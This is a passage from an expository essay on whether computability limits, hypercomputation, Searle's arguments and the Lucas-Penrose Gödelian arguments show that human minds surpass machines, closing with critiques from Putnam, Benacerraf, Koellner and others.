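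The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The halting function is also a counterexample to this claim, because it is fully rule-governed but no standard computer can compute it, even with unlimited memory and time.

Almost all functions are uncomputable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a single infinite list. The functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number cannot all be listed. Given any list of them, one can define a function that differs from the first function on the list at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, and this function is not on the list. There are therefore more functions than programs, so a mechanism could in principle behave with perfect regularity and still match no program.

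### Attempts to supply the missing premise

Dennett argued in 1978 that any good psychology would give us a reason to apply the Church-Turing thesis to the mind. A theory that explains intelligence must break the mind down into parts that need less and less intelligence, until it reaches parts that need none. Otherwise it leaves an unexplained little man, or homunculus, inside the head. Dennett thought that "any fool can do" a task that requires no intelligence, so a clerk can do it by rote. If so, the thesis applies to every basic operation of the mind.

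Copeland replies in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that a part can be unintelligent and still do something that no clerk can. He imagines a device that receives two electric charges and stores their sum. If charge could take any value, this device would add numbers with infinitely many digits, including numbers whose digits no Turing machine could generate. No clerk could do that, yet the device contains no homunculus. Piccinini adds that psychologists need not describe the mind as a set of procedures. They can explain an ability by identifying components and showing how these work together, as a physiologist explains digestion.

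In 1980 the philosopher Judson Webb argued instead that a person has only finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many states of the surroundings, and he credited both points to Turing. But Turing was describing someone doing a calculation, who has to keep its stages distinct to avoid getting confused. As Piccinini points out, this does not show how many states a person can be in at other times, and neuroscientists routinely describe neurons with quantities that vary continuously. Physics might still limit the number of brain states, for example through the Bekenstein bound, but the argument would then rest on physics rather than on the 1936 thesis.

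Piccinini also points out that the brain may not compute anything, a possibility that both sides tend to forget. A stomach is a mechanism, but nobody explains digestion by saying that the stomach runs a program. He distinguishes two versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The modest version covers only devices that compute, so we can apply it to the brain only if we already know that the brain computes. The bold version covers every physical system. It fails for any truly random process, and even if true, it would not explain what is special about minds, since it would apply equally to the weather.

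This is a strong objection to computationalism, the theory that computations in the brain explain our mental abilities. It is weaker against the claim that a computer could perform as the brain does. Planets do not compute their orbits, but astronomers simulate those orbits very well. Piccinini denies that computers can closely approximate every physical system, because nobody can predict which way a random system will go, and a simulation of a chaotic system soon diverges from the original. But a simulated brain, like Turing's imitation of the differential analyser, only has to give the right sort of answer.

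### What a non-computable brain would need

Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. Theorists have described several ways a physical system might do this, each requiring a resource that ordinary computers lack. A non-computable brain would have to contain a similar resource.

Turing introduced oracle machines in his doctoral thesis of 1938. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra basic operation, which gives the values of a function that no Turing machine can compute. The machine writes an input on its tape between special marker symbols and enters a "call" state. A component that Turing called an oracle then puts the machine into one of two further states, representing 1 or 0, and the program continues from there.

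Suppose the oracle answers questions about halting. To settle Goldbach's conjecture, the machine would write out a program that searches for a counterexample, and then call the oracle once. An answer of 0 would mean that the search never ends, so the conjecture is true.

Turing said nothing about how an oracle might work, except that it could not be a machine, and he used the idea only to classify mathematical problems. Copeland thinks the brain might be an oracle machine. It would then be a mechanism that runs a program, yet no digital computer could simulate it. This would require a natural process that follows a non-computable function, and neurons that can use it. Such a brain would not show that machine intelligence is impossible, because engineers might learn to use the same process.

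A continuous quantity could serve as an oracle if it had exactly the right value. If all halting questions are put in order and answered with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the answers form an endless string of binary digits. With a point in front, the string is a number between 0 and 1. Copeland describes a device that stores a charge of exactly that size, from which a machine reads off whichever digit it needs. Real charge cannot store this number, because it comes in multiples of the electron's charge. One coulomb is about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> of these units, enough to record only about 62 binary digits.

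In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann (2003) presents a model of artificial neural networks that similarly goes beyond Turing machines. Each unit in such a network multiplies the signals it receives by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If a weight can be any real number, its digits can hold an infinite table of answers, which simple arithmetic can extract. For example, doubling the binary number 0.101 gives 1.01, and the 1 before the point is the first digit of the original. Removing that 1 and doubling again gives 0.1, so the second digit is 0. Another doubling gives 1.0, so the third is 1.

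Each doubling also doubles any error in the weight. An error of one part in 10<sup>15</sup> grows to about 1 after fifty doublings, which makes the fiftieth digit unreadable. The network therefore needs a quantity that stays constant to infinitely many decimal places, and nothing in a warm, wet brain is likely to be that stable.

According to *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the network needs only to toss a biased coin whose probability of coming up 1 is a suitable real number, so no unit has to handle the exact number directly. The units receive only 0s and 1s, but by counting them, the network can estimate the probability and so recover its digits. This is extremely slow, because each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. Twenty digits take about a trillion tosses, or about 35 years at a thousand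 tosses a second. The bias would also have to stay perfectly constant throughout.

Chalmers argued in 1996 that noise makes all such schemes irrelevant. If random fluctuations swamp everything beyond the tenth decimal place, a digital simulation that keeps twenty places does as well as the system itself. Copeland replies that this assumes a fixed limit to precision. If a system could keep becoming more precise, each level of precision might require a new program, and there might be no effective method for finding the next one. He also mentions work by Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag on networks with limited precision that still exceed Turing machines. Copeland is right as a point of logic, but a brain has a limited size and a nearly constant temperature, so there is little reason to expect its precision to improve indefinitely.

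In general relativity, clocks can run at different rates in different gravitational fields, and in some solutions of the equations the difference is infinite. Suppose a computer orbits a rotating black hole while an observer falls in. In the idealised solution, the observer can receive signals from the computer's entire endless future within a finite time on the observer's own clock. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If the observer has received nothing by a certain moment, the program never halts.

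The mathematician István Németi and his colleagues maintain that such a computer is consistent with accepted physics and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people might build one some day. The setup needs a suitable black hole and a machine that never breaks down or runs out of energy or memory. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms have access to anything like this, and he is surely right, since nothing in the head bends spacetime significantly.

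In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes how sound spreads, can turn a computable starting wave with infinitely fine detail into a non-computable one. A wave is computable if a Turing machine can calculate its height at any point as accurately as desired.

A spherical wave illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that it starts at rest, that its height at distance *r* from the centre is *f*(*r*), and that it travels one unit of distance in one unit of time. Solving the equation for the height at the centre at time 1 gives

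*f*(1) + *f*′(1),

where *f*′(1) is the slope of the starting wave at distance 1. The height at the centre therefore depends on a slope, and a wave can have computable heights without having a computable slope.

Such a wave can be constructed by numbering all the programs that take no input, running them side by side, and adding a ripple to the wave whenever one halts. If program *k* is the *n*th to halt, its ripple is at most 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> high, crosses zero at distance 1, and has a slope of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> there. The ripples become small at a known rate, so a machine can calculate the height of the whole wave to any accuracy by adding up enough of them. But the *k*th binary digit of *f*′(1) is 1 if program *k* halts and 0 if it never does. Since *f*(1) is zero, the height at the centre at time 1 equals *f*′(1), and anyone who could read all its digits could solve the halting problem.

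This case requires a wave with endlessly finer ripples and a way to measure its height exactly. Air cannot carry such a wave, because if the first ripple is one metre wide and each one after it is half as wide as the last, the ripples are narrower than an atom after 34 halvings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether nature allows the starting conditions that Pour-El and Richards used.

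In a related discovery in quantum physics, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved from 2015 onwards that no algorithm can tell, for every material in a certain class of idealised models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They did this by encoding the halting problem in the description of the material. The proof shows that some general questions about physical systems have no computable answer, but a computer might still be able to simulate each system. Ordinary Turing machines, for example, are easy to simulate, even though no algorithm can determine, for every one of them, whether it will halt. Similarly, there might be no general method for finding out whether a person would ever say a certain word if they lived for ever, even if a computer could simulate every conversation they had.

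### The case against hypercomputation

Gandy's theorem of 1980 is the most precise reply. It concerns devices that satisfy four principles. One limits the number of kinds of basic part in the device. Another, which Gandy called local causation, requires every change to depend only on the immediate surroundings of the part that changes. The proof is roughly that if there are finitely many kinds of part, and the parts cannot be packed together without limit, they can form only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood, so a finite table can list what happens next in each. A Turing machine can then use the table to work out the device's next state one neighbourhood at a time, even if the device changes everywhere at once.

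Gandy believed that every discrete, deterministic machine satisfies his principles. In *Physical Computation* (2007), Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir disagree and describe idealised machines that do not satisfy them. One is Németi's computer, which works in separate steps and involves no chance, but what the observer sees depends on infinitely many earlier steps, which Gandy's principles do not allow. The theorem also does not cover devices that use exact quantities, because they are not discrete.

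The brain seems to respect local causation, since nerve signals travel at limited speeds and neurons influence one another through physical contact and nearby chemicals. But its voltages and concentrations appear to vary continuously, so the theorem does not prove that a Turing machine can simulate it. The theorem does limit the possible sources of non-computability. Someone who argues that the brain is non-computable would have to point to the exact values of continuous quantities, or to a physical process stranger than any neuroscientists have found.

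Davis (2002) raised a different objection in *Precision and Turing-computability*, arguing that the weights in Siegelmann's networks are in effect inputs. If the designer may choose any real number as a weight, the network can produce any output because the weight already contains the answers. He developed the point in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, where he argued that nobody could program a hypercomputer without already having something non-computable to put into it.

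Davis's objection is hard to answer for the networks. A weight chosen at random would almost certainly be non-computable, because almost every real number is, but its digits would be noise and would answer halting questions no better than tossing a coin. A useful weight would need exactly the right digits, and neither an engineer nor natural selection has any way of supplying them. The objection does not work against Németi's computer or the wave equation, because in both cases the starting data are computable. Those schemes are implausible because they need endless time or endlessly fine detail.

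It would also be hard to show that a device could compute something a Turing machine cannot. Suppose that someone found a box that seemed to solve the halting problem and had answered a million questions correctly. A Turing machine with a table of a million entries could have given the same answers. However long the test continued, the record would be finite, and every finite record fits some computable function. Davis likewise concluded that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one. Even checking the box's answers would be difficult. Investigators could confirm that a program halts by running it for long enough, but they would often have no way to confirm that a program never halts.

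Nobody could establish by observation alone whether a brain is a hypercomputer, because every finite record fits some computable function and infinitely many non-computable ones. Copeland argues that a non-computable function might still be the best account of some device, even one that a finite table could imitate. Similarly, we say that a pocket calculator adds because that is the best account of how it works, even though it handles only finitely many sums and a table could replace it.

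That is a fair description of how scientists could come to accept hypercomputation. They would need a well-tested physical theory in which some process follows a non-computable function, and then evidence that the process occurs in the brain. At present they have neither. Davis, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, writes that there is every reason to believe that our brains execute algorithms, and that whether they do anything else "remains unknown", although Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours the view that they do not. This seems right. The possibility that Copeland describes leaves a real gap in the argument, but no observation so far suggests that the brain uses hypercomputation.

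### Searle: simulating a mind is not having one

Searle's objection is different, because he accepts that a computer can simulate the brain. In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he asked whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a digital computer can simulate what the brain does. He thought the answer to the last question was obviously yes. He said it followed "trivially" from Church's thesis, because a computer can simulate anything that people can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. Copeland uses a later version of this passage as an example of the Church-Turing fallacy. The workings of an oracle machine are also a precise set of steps, but no digital computer can simulate them. Searle, one of the best-known critics of artificial intelligence, therefore conceded an important premise to his opponents for a bad reason.

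Searle denied that the mind is a program, based on his Chinese room argument of 1980. In the argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. By following the instructions, which amount to a computer program, he passes back answers that seem to come from a native speaker, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, and that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either.

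The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, doing the work of a processor, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the instructions and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this does not refute it, because the memorised program might support a separate understanding that the man is unaware of, just as a single neuron does not understand what the person understands. Philosophers still disagree about this.

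Copeland adds that the Chinese room argument works only if the man can perform every step by hand. The man could not perform the special step of an oracle machine, so the argument would not refute the suggestion that the mind is the program of such a machine.

In the 1990 address Searle added an argument against the idea that the brain is a digital computer. He claimed that a physical object counts as a computer only because somebody interprets its states as symbols. Under a generous enough interpretation, he argued, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program. Calling the brain a computer would then be empty, because everything would be one. Searle admitted that a stricter definition, which required the right causal connections between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he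 thought that even then the symbols would exist only for an observer.

Neither argument gives any reason to expect a machine to perform worse than a person. The Chinese room argument assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so someone who needed a contract translated could rely on them whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Someone writing a letter in WordStar needs a machine that responds to the keys, as a computer does and a wall does not, whatever one decides about the status of symbols. Searle accepted the view that computers can simulate mental processes, which he called "Weak AI".

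## The argument that human mathematicians outdo every machine

To show that the Church-Turing thesis rules out machine intelligence, a critic has to name something that people can do and no Turing machine can. The best-known candidate comes from mathematics. In 1931 Gödel proved that every consistent set of axioms and rules for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Thirty years later the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that, for any given machine, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine can never prove. If he was right, no computer could fully match a human mathematician.

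### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The axioms and rules must be so exact that a mechanical procedure can check whether a formula is an axiom and whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines. The system is consistent if there is no statement for which it proves both the statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem in a form that includes an improvement by the logician J. Barkley Rosser:

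**Any consistent formal system *F* in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete: its language contains statements that *F* neither proves nor disproves.**

The "certain amount" need only include a few basic rules for addition and multiplication. A system that deals only with addition can be complete. The theorem does not identify any statement that is unprovable in every system, because anyone can add an undecided statement to the axioms and then prove it in one line. The enlarged system will have undecided statements of its own.

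Gödel originally proved the theorem for one large system and certain extensions of it. To cover every formal system, logicians needed an exact definition of "mechanical procedure", which Turing's machines provided. A Turing machine can list all the theorems of a formal system by checking each possible proof in order, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on machines that list theorems.

Gödel's proof begins by giving every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be coded as 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they can have numbers too. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a question of arithmetic, and *F* can settle each case by calculation.

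The next step is to construct a statement about its own number. Some formulas have a gap, *x*, where a number can go, such as "*x* is even". Take the formula with number *n*, put *n* itself in the gap, and let *d*(*n*) be the number of the resulting statement. Now consider this formula:

*F* contains no proof of the statement with number *d*(*x*).

It also has a number, say *k*. Putting *k* in the gap gives a statement, *G*:

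*F* contains no proof of the statement with number *d*(*k*).

But *d*(*k*) is the number of the statement that results from putting *k* in the gap of formula *k*, and that statement is *G*. So *G* is true if and only if *F* contains no proof of *G*. Logicians call *G* the Gödel sentence of *F*. Written out in full, it is the statement of arithmetic that no whole number has a certain property that one can check by calculation.

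Suppose *F* contained a proof of *G*. By checking that proof, *F* could also prove that a proof of *G* exists. This is the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it contains no proof of *G*, and *G* is true. *F* does not prove the negation of *G* either, provided it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. In 1936 Rosser found a more complicated sentence that *F* can neither prove nor disprove as long as *F* is consistent.

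The first half of this reasoning can be carried out inside *F*, so *F* proves the following conditional statement:

If *F* is consistent, then *G*.

If *F* also proved that it was consistent, it would prove *G*, which no consistent system of this kind can do. Such a system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

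1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions.
2. People can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of that system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person, standing outside the system, can see that the sentence is true.
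5. The machine therefore cannot do everything that the person's mind can do.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The machine may make random choices, for instance by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in the past half-minute. Lucas only requires that it choose among valid steps, all of which are already in the formal system.

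An obvious response is to add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. An engineer could instead add a rule that supplies an endless series of Gödel sentences. But because the rule is finite, the enlarged machine is still a formal system, and it has a Gödel sentence that the rule does not supply. Lucas compared this to the whole numbers, where every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others.

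Lucas could have based his argument on the halting problem, which concerns machines directly. In his retrospective *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove, but says that Gödel's gave him something more because it raises the question of truth. If the machine is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and that sentence is true.

If the argument works, it rules out intelligent digital computers but leaves open whether people could build a mind of some other kind. Lucas expected engineers to build machines that could reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though no single machine that could reproduce all of it. He allowed that they might create a mind from a very complicated system of valves and relays, but said it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". This exception does not cover digital computers.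 They follow definite rules however complicated their programs are, so the second step applies to them.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most critics reject the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system itself proves that much. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the standard response to an argument that most experts agree fails.

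People have good reasons to believe that some familiar systems are consistent. In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, using a principle that does not follow from those axioms. But machines can use such principles too. A program that lists the theorems of standard set theory will eventually list both the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the Gödel sentence for Peano arithmetic. To outdo every machine, a person would have to recognise the consistency of any consistent system that a defender of machine intelligence might propose.

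That is a lot to ask, as Goldbach's conjecture shows. Suppose someone adds the conjecture to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. The system can prove this by checking all the possibilities for that number, and the result contradicts the new axiom, so the system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Anyone who could see whether the system is consistent could therefore settle the conjecture, which no mathematician has done.

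No Turing machine can decide, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. A machine that could do this would solve the halting problem for programs that search a system for a contradiction and stop if they find one. Deciding consistency is therefore the sort of function an impossibility argument needs, but only if people can compute it. History suggests that they cannot. Mathematicians used naive set theory, which treats almost any description as defining a set, before anyone noticed that it was inconsistent. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to his own new system of logic. Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent. If Church could not see the inconsistency in a system he had designed himself, nobody is likely to see at a glance whether a system describing an entire human mind is consistent.

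Lucas answered that he did not need to inspect the machine. If it is equivalent to him, as someone claims, then it is consistent provided that he is. He thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency on the basis of informal arguments, though no formal proof is available. He also thought that people must assume they are consistent if they are to think at all. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out, people might have to make this assumption and still be inconsistent.

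Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, a reply to Lucas, calls the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence that puts Lucas in the same position as the machine:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.

Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts the sentence, but if he does not, the rest of us can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude that our minds are fundamentally different from his, because we can assert the sentence only because it is about him. A person who can assert a machine's Gödel sentence may likewise have no advantage over the machine except that the sentence is about the machine.

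Other critics doubted the idealised mind that the argument needs. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that any person's total output is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still do, not what they will have done by the time they die. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis had questioned how much Lucas could do even in principle. Lewis described "Lucas arithmetic", which contains all the truths that repeated use of Gödel's reasoning would yield, and saw no reason to think that Lucas could tell in general whether a statement belonged to it. Lucas answered that he needed only one truth that the machine could not prove. That is correct, but it has to be a truth that the particular machine said to match him cannot prove, and he has to know that the machine is consistent.

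Asserting the Gödel sentence of every proposed machine would not be safe either. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) proves general theorems which imply that Lucas's arithmetic is inconsistent.

### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not restrict such machines, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict, and they are not willing to assert just any statement. He considered a machine that would reject whichever of two contradictory statements had the longer proof, but objected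 that this rule would be arbitrary and irrational.

He was right about that rule, and right that people are not simply inconsistent systems, but it does not follow that they are consistent ones. They may instead be fallible and correct themselves, which is how Turing thought about intelligent machines. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he agreed that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine might show if it was not claimed to be infallible. He thought it only fair to judge machines by the standard we apply to mathematicians, who make mistakes when they try out new techniques.

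In 1950 Turing returned to what he called the "mathematical objection". He noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect was free from the limits that apply to machines. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they should not be too pleased when a machine gives one, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas had a good answer to this last point. He argued that if the mind is a machine, it must be equivalent to some particular machine, so he only has to beat whichever one is proposed. He had no comparable answer to the point that nobody had proved humans free from the limits on machines.

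Lucas claimed that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, because it would correct itself by definite rules. A simple machine shows why this does not help him. It provisionally accepts every statement of the form "no whole number has this property", where it can check the property by calculation. It tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for each statement, taking the statements in rotation, and withdraws a statement if it finds a counterexample. It never withdraws a true statement, and it eventually withdraws every false one.

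All the Gödel sentences constructed above have this form, so the machine permanently accepts the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and eventually rejects that of every inconsistent one. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because no machine could list exactly the statements that this one never withdraws. However, many of the statements it accepts at any given time may be false, and it cannot determine which of them it will keep.

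This machine is far from intelligent, but it shows that a person who gets Gödel sentences right in the long run, after making and correcting mistakes, is doing something a machine can do too. Lucas's argument works only if there is some class of mathematical judgements that people never get wrong, and know they never get wrong.

### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty. Constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires an exact description of the system, and a description of the human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Benacerraf concluded that a person may be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

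Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct the sentence. They could, since constructing it is a mechanical task. But even if they gave him a million pages describing a program, followed by its Gödel sentence, he would still have to know either that the program was consistent or that it described his own mind, and he could not learn either from their help with the construction.

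Gödel had drawn a similarly cautious conclusion before Lucas wrote. On 26 December 1951 Gödel gave a lecture at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, in which he argued that at least one of two things must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine.
- There are mathematical problems that are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human being could solve them by any method.

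He had in mind Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions of equations. For example, *x*² = 2*y*² + 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2. For more complicated equations, it can be very hard to find out whether a solution exists.

One of the two must hold if every mathematical statement that people could ever prove is true. If the first alternative is false, some machine produces exactly those statements. The machine is consistent because everything it produces is true, so its Gödel sentence is also true. But the machine does not produce that sentence, so people can never prove it. They cannot disprove it either, because it is true, so deciding it is a problem that people can never solve.

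Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative because he thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it posed questions it could not answer. This is a philosophical conviction, and he acknowledged that his theorems were compatible with both alternatives. The conviction is hard to justify, since there is no obvious reason why a species that can ask a question must be able to answer it.

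The philosopher Peter Koellner made these arguments precise in a two-part 2018 article, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*. In the first part, he extends the language of arithmetic so that it can express truth and what an idealised mathematician can know. He assumes that everything this mathematician knows is true, that the mathematician knows whatever follows logically from known statements, and that they know these principles. One can prove Gödel's disjunction from such assumptions, but not the claim that the mind surpasses every machine.

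Koellner drew on earlier work by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson. In the 1980s Reinhardt showed that the assumptions about knowledge are consistent with the idealised mathematician being equivalent to a Turing machine. Carlson proved in 2000 that they are even consistent with the mathematician *knowing* that such a machine exists. But the mathematician cannot know which machine it is. A mathematician who knew that it was machine 17, say, would know that machine 17 was consistent, since everything the mathematician knows is true. The mathematician would therefore know machine 17's Gödel sentence, which that machine cannot produce.

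These results confirm what Benacerraf suggested. They also rest on assumptions very favourable to Lucas, because the idealised mathematician never makes a mistake or runs out of time. If his conclusion does not follow even for this mathematician, Gödel's theorem gives no reason to accept it for real ones.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's in 1989, in *The Emperor's New Mind*. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a new one that would not require anyone to inspect a machine and judge that it was consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary by Chalmers, which runs roughly as follows:

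1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So *F* is sound, and it remains sound if I add the statement "I am *F*". Call the enlarged system *F*′.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But given the supposition that I am *F*, the system *F*′ captures everything I can know.
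6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my mathematical reasoning.

Chalmers thought that the weakest point was the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. He argued that this claim leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The sentence *S*, "I am never certain of *S*," shows the problem. If I were certain of *S*, *S* would be false, and I would be certain of a falsehood. If I am certain that I never make such a mistake, I can conclude that I am never certain of *S*. But that is what *S* states, so I am now certain of *S*.

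This contradiction arises without the supposition that a formal system captures my reasoning, so Penrose cannot conclude that the supposition is to blame for the contradiction he derives. An immaterial soul that was certain of its own soundness would face the same problem. Koellner's first system avoids the paradox because none of its sentences refer to whether they themselves are known. In the second part of his article, he therefore examined Penrose's argument in a richer system that allows such sentences, with restrictions to prevent contradictions. Gödel's disjunction was again provable with suitable restrictions, but Penrose's conclusion was neither provable nor refutable.

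Other critics denied that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes can be corrected, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. Mathematicians have no independent way of picking out the unassailable truths. If they could later withdraw such a judgement, it was not infallible, but if "unassailable" means "never withdrawn", nobody knows yet which judgements qualify.

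The logician Solomon Feferman pointed out technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorem, to which Penrose replied in 1996. Feferman later made the more general objection that such arguments confuse how the mathematical mind works with the totality of what it can prove. Mathematicians guess, draw pictures, try special cases and look for analogies, rather than deriving theorems one after another from fixed axioms. A formal system might list exactly the theorems they could eventually prove and still be a very poor description of how they find them. Conversely, the fact that mathematicians do not think like a formal system does not rule out a program that could do what they do.

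Penrose inferred from his argument that physics must contain processes that no Turing machine can simulate, and that the brain uses them. Known quantum theory is not enough, because quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines, so he appealed to a theory that physicists have yet to discover. He suggested that the relevant processes occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in neural activity because the brain is warm and its proteins are flexible. He added that Penrose himself concedes that classical physics describes how neurons fire. Chalmers observed that readers who reject the argument from Gödel's theorem have little reason to believe the physics. This seems right, because Penrose's main evidence that such processes exist is that mathematicians supposedly need them.

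### Recent versions

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss and their colleagues applied Gödel's theorem to physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They regard a final theory of physics as a formal system from which space and time can be derived by calculation. Such a system, they argue from Gödel's theorem and related results, would leave some truths about the world underivable. They conclude that we can grasp these truths only by "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation, because any simulation would follow an algorithm.

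The objection to the last step is that a computer can simulate something without being able to prove every truth about it. A computer can imitate any Turing machine step by step, although no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt. Likewise, a universe can follow an algorithm from one moment to the next even if some questions about it are undecidable. The appeal to non-algorithmic understanding assumes that people can know truths that no algorithm yields, which is what Lucas and Penrose had tried to prove.

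Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more modest result and say that it is not meant to separate human reasoning from every AI system. They consider a system that either answers a question or abstains, and they define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people *trust* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
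- The system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human being has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Their theorem is that a system that is accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning. In the simplest version of the proof, the system, *A*, always finishes and uses no randomness. Its task is to determine whether a given program always halts. The proof uses a program that first runs *A* on the program's own text. If *A* answers that the program always halts, the program goes into an endless loop. If *A* gives any other answer or abstains, the program halts.

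If *A* answered that this program always halts, it would be wrong. Since *A* is accurate, it does not give that answer, so the program halts. People who trust *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but *A* cannot give the same answer without making it false.

Other versions of the theorem apply when time is limited. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people who trust *A* can easily prove will not halt within *T* steps, while *A* has to abstain unless it runs for almost *T* steps or longer. Another version requires only that the probabilities *A* gives are within 0.25 of the true ones, rather than perfectly accurate. If *A* also always finishes, then some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet *A* always abstains on it.

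The mathematics is correct, but the phrase "provably correct" needs qualifying, because the human proof that the program halts assumes that *A* is accurate. *A* can produce the same proof if allowed the same assumption, or can at least prove that *if* *A* is accurate, the program halts. Putnam made the same reply to Lucas. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on tests or incomplete evidence, so the people in their theorem may not *know* that the program halts, even though they are right.

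The definition of human-level reasoning is also stricter than the usual one, since a single failure is enough to fall short of it. Humans would fall short of a similar definition. Suppose a lamp will come on at noon unless Alice predicts that it will. If Alice never makes a wrong prediction, she cannot predict that the lamp will come on, and so it does. Her friends, who trust her, can predict this correctly. Alice would therefore fail to reason at a human level, even though her friends know no more about lamps than she does. A second AI system could likewise solve the problem that *A* cannot, but it would then face a similar problem about itself.

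## The argument that human intelligence is too complex to engineer

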